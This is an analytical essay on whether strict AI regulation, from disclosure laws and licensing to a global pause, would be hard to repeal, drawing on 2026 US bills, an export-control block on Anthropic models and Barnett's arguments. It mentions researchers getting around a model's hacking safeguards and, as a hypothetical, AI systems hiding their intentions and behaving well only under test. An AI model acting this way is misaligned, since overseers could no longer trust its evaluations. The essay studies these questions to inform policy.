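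Meanwhile, senators were discussing stronger powers. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Citing a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published any text.

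LaCasse reports that OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

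Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. None would override stronger state laws, so states could still add their own rules.

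Over about 18 months, the leading proposals went from a ten-year ban on state regulation to federal control over which models companies may release. None of the three proposals had become law by 4 December.

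## Would strict AI oversight be harder to undo than other rules?

No strict AI regime has existed long enough to study. One way to test whether AI oversight would become locked in is to ask who could end each kind of oversight and what would make them do it. Disclosure duties and national licensing laws look reversible. Only a global pause with its own enforcement powers could plausibly become permanent, and it would also be the hardest to set up.

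### Disclosure duties

Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a disclosure law for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Each legislature could repeal its own law, and Congress could override all three at once. President Trump ended a similar federal duty by executive order.

These duties may still last a long time, because they are so light that companies have little reason to fight them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, estimates that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Duties this light cannot hold a technology back for ten years, so they would not meet Barnett's threshold even if no legislature ever repealed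 them.

### Licences and blocked releases

The United States briefly blocked two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

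On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls.

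Officials linked the quick clearance to international rivalry. A department spokesman said the department had worked to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI" (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick gave a similar reason in a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The episode shows that officials can lift a block quickly, but it is weak evidence about how easily a licensing law could be undone, because the people who imposed these controls could remove them without a vote. Ending a licensing law would normally take an act of Congress, although a sympathetic agency could leave the law with little effect by approving almost every application.

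How hard strict AI oversight would be to undo also depends on what happens if officials do nothing. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill that would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. A model would stay legal unless somebody acted. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. If AI licences worked the same way, an understaffed regulator could hold the technology back without ever deciding to.

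Licensed companies might defend the law. A forum post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, describes a fictional future in which models above a certain size need a licence, free models disappear and the largest companies' profits double. Large banks have the same profit motive to keep costly rules. Licensed AI companies would want to keep the law and still get their own models approved quickly. The licensing system could then last for decades and keep out newcomers without slowing the technology much.

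### Who could end a global pause?

Any government that agreed to an AI pause by treaty could later leave. The United States accused Russia of cheating on a treaty on medium-range missiles and withdrew in 2019, six months after giving notice. If either the United States or China left the pause, the other would have little reason to stay.

A treaty can become permanent and still lose a member. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

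In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett compares countries that might break a pause to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest. He expects the reward for breaking an AI pause to be much larger, because a country that developed advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore thinks only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he calls this conclusion uncertain.

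An international pause that depends on governments' consent is easier to end than most national laws, because one powerful government can wreck it. It would be hard to undo only if some authority were strong enough to stop members from leaving. Governments would have to give up a great deal of power to create that authority, and few would do so unless they already thought the danger was extreme.

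### Ending a pause without proof of safety

Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He doubts that companies could supply such proof within decades if the law required it.

Governments often relax rules without proof of safety. The FDA relaxed its blood donation rules after monitoring found no rise in infections, and biologists resumed their DNA experiments once they had ways to contain them. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable even though Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards). Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had found that weaker models could identify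 the same software flaws.

This reply works less well against the danger Barnett has in mind. Testers can measure how often a known jailbreak succeeds by trying it thousands of times, but they learn much less from repeated good behaviour if the system can recognise a test and behave well only then. One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested permitting particular kinds of AI as experts became confident in them. Governments could then narrow a pause without deciding whether every possible system was safe. But a law that required strict proof for all advanced systems would probably last as long as Barnett fears.

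### Stored-up computing power

Lifting a pause could look more dangerous the longer it lasted. Chips and training methods would keep improving, so companies could build far more powerful systems as soon as the pause ended. AI researchers call this stored-up potential a compute overhang. Barnett thinks governments that expected this jump in capability might keep extending the pause, or lift it only very slowly.

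He notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, and cites one estimate that the computing needed for image recognition halved every nine months. After a five-year pause at those rates, the same money would buy about four times as much computing, and each operation would achieve about 100 times as much. The first systems built afterward could have the equivalent of about 400 times the computing power of the last ones built before the pause.

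Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in steps. If they let effective computing power double every six months, phasing in a 400-fold increase would take more than four years, and longer if chips and methods kept improving. But a five-year pause would then mean more than nine years of restrictions, close to Barnett's ten-year threshold.

The jump might be smaller than this, because methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers could not test them on large systems, and governments could also restrict chip production. An overhang would also make ending or breaking the pause more profitable, so it would give governments reasons both to keep the pause and to end it.

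### Cheap training and surveillance

A pause would get harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Barnett estimates that training human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He calculates that even if an international ban on making chips raised the price of computing by 1,000 percent, hardware improvements could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better methods would shorten that time.

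The authorities would then have to watch small laboratories and private computers, and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Barnett quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones, that every citizen must wear around the neck. Barnett adds that the distrust and corruption created by such a system might outlast the pause.

This is a better argument that a long pause would fail than that it would last. A commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. According to another comment, about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so some governments would accept the surveillance. But a global pause would need democracies to accept it too.

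For some years, governments could enforce a pause by watching the few companies that make advanced chips and the large data centres that use them. They would need to search private homes only if the pause lasted until training became cheap enough to do there. They would have a reason to end the pause before then, to avoid such searches.

Barnett also expects other groups to push for a pause, such as people afraid of losing their jobs to AI. This may be the most realistic way for a pause to last a long time. However, a pause that lasts because voters want it is not locked in, since they could change their minds and end it.

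### When AI does the enforcing

Many past rollbacks depended on people being free to object. Motorcyclists lobbied against helmet laws, car owners complained to Congress about the seat-belt interlock, and companies challenged rules in court. If AI makes rules cheap to enforce and dangerous to oppose, those reversals may be a poor guide to the future.

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for roughly every 180. AI systems that read messages and watch video could do much of the same work with far fewer staff. Human staff can also refuse orders. East German security forces mostly held back from the crowds that brought down the government that autumn, but software that obeyed every command would act against such crowds if ordered to.

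Dissent can become risky even without mass surveillance. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the Department of War, in their view, appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. A company that needs a permit for its next model may hesitate to campaign against the permit requirement.

Winter and Bullock suggest testing whether AI systems refuse illegal orders, and forbidding officials to use systems that do badly. This could restrain a government that broke the law to stay in power, but it would not help people who opposed a very strict pause that their legislature had lawfully adopted.

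No historical cases support the argument about AI enforcement. It is also mainly about government power, since a government could use AI to entrench itself whether or not it regulated AI companies. Oversight would add to that danger if it left the government as the only owner of advanced systems. In this respect, a pause that exempted armies and police would be riskier than one that covered them.

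### The worry that oversight will disappear

Most technologies that are still banned have few customers, whereas AI companies have an enormous market to gain. Governments also worry that other countries will not wait. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which the United States bans most AI work and researchers move abroad. Within one to four years, the world faces the same danger again, but more of the research takes place in countries that care less about safety.

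In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) fears that such pressures will destroy oversight that people need. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that technology companies promote it because they prefer freedom to accountability. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri considers the sacrifice pointless because leads in AI are short-lived. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.

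The pressure to skip oversight could be greatest when oversight matters most. A system that promised one country a decisive military advantage would need especially careful checks, but a government afraid of falling behind other countries would be tempted to skip them. The American evidence from 2026 is mixed. The government added controls as models became better at hacking, but it lifted the strictest one within three weeks.

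Deregulation can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, partly because Congress would have struggled to reverse it. Only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. The same veto players who make a strict law hard to repeal could have kept the ban in place long after the reasons for it had gone.

A licensing law in one country seems more likely to be loosened early than to become permanent, because companies, customers and security officials would all have reasons to push for looser rules. That could change if licensed companies came to rely on the law to protect them from competitors.

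### Preparing to regulate without committing early

Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect, so they want governments to avoid strict rules until the need is clear. Meanwhile, they want governments to build up their ability to regulate, which takes years. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, includes reporting duties, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and much more spending on expert staff. It also favours if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test.

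Most of these measures would be easy to undo. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government might abuse those powers. Winter and Bullock concede that a better-equipped regulator might intervene too readily, and they rely on elected officials to restrain it.

Another weakness of the strategy is that if a serious danger appeared suddenly, governments would adopt strict rules in an emergency. Higgs found that some emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. Winter and Bullock expect well-informed governments to be less heavy-handed in their response. An if-then rule could also state in advance when it would stop applying.

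Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars loosens and one set in operations tightens. At Barnett's 2023 price, 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same training run costs $25 million five years later, which is well below a $100 million threshold but still meets one set at 10²⁶ operations. An agency allowed to adjust the threshold could correct either drift, but it could also use that power to regulate many more companies. Legislators could guard against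 that by letting the agency raise the threshold freely but requiring a vote before it lowers the threshold past a set point.

### A licensing law that expires every two years

The size of the majority needed to renew a law with an expiry date partly determines how long the law lasts. Suppose a licensing law expires every two years unless renewed. For it to last more than ten years, the legislature must renew it five times in a row.

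In a hypothetical case, each renewal has a 95 percent chance of getting a simple majority and a 70 percent chance of getting two-thirds while the danger is real. If the danger ends and legislators notice, the chances fall to 40 and 10 percent. If it ends but they keep renewing the law out of habit or fear of blame, the chances stay at 95 and 70 percent.

| Situation | Chance of lasting over ten years, simple majority | Chance of lasting over ten years, two-thirds |
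|---|---|---|
| The danger continues | 77% | 17% |
| The danger has passed and legislators notice | 1% | Almost 0% |
| The danger has passed but legislators renew by habit | 77% | 17% |

If renewal requires a simple majority, a law that people still need has a 23 percent chance of lapsing by its tenth year. Requiring two-thirds raises that to 83 percent. The two-thirds rule also makes an unnecessary law much less likely to last, but only if legislators renew by habit. If they judge the danger correctly, the simple-majority rule is already enough to end an unnecessary law. These figures treat each vote as independent, which exaggerates the chance of a lapse, because a legislature that has found a two-thirds majority once will probably find it again.

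The two-thirds rule would also let 34 of the 100 US senators end the law or demand concessions for renewing it. The rule might not bind a later Congress, which could pass a new licensing law by the ordinary procedure, though most bills already need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

Accidental lapses often have little to do with the size of the majority. The security rules for chemical plants had overwhelming support but expired because the Senate did not vote in time. A guaranteed vote before the deadline would reduce that risk under either rule, as would a short automatic extension when the two chambers pass different versions.

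### Exit conditions and independent review

Legislators may renew a restriction because the danger continues or out of habit, and voting rules do not separate the two cases, as the identical rows in the table show. Legislators would need evidence of whether the danger had passed, and a written exit condition could specify that evidence.

When the government restricted Fable, no agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials acted. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A law could end a restriction once the score fell below a set level. But the companies should not control the scoring, because they would gain from a low score.

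Hidden intentions are harder to measure, so the condition for ending a pause might have to be a completed task instead, such as an agreed programme of tests. The law would also have to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. If the pause continued, officials could prolong it by doing nothing, but if it ended, companies could gain by delaying the tests.

Independent reviewers could report on the evidence before each renewal vote. They should neither build AI nor issue the licences. They would also need protection from politicians who disliked their findings, since recent American administrations have dismissed the EPA's scientific advisers. Long, overlapping terms would make it harder for one government to replace them all. Reviewing a global pause would be more difficult, because reviewers would need access to commercial laboratories and to military ones, which governments guard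 closely.
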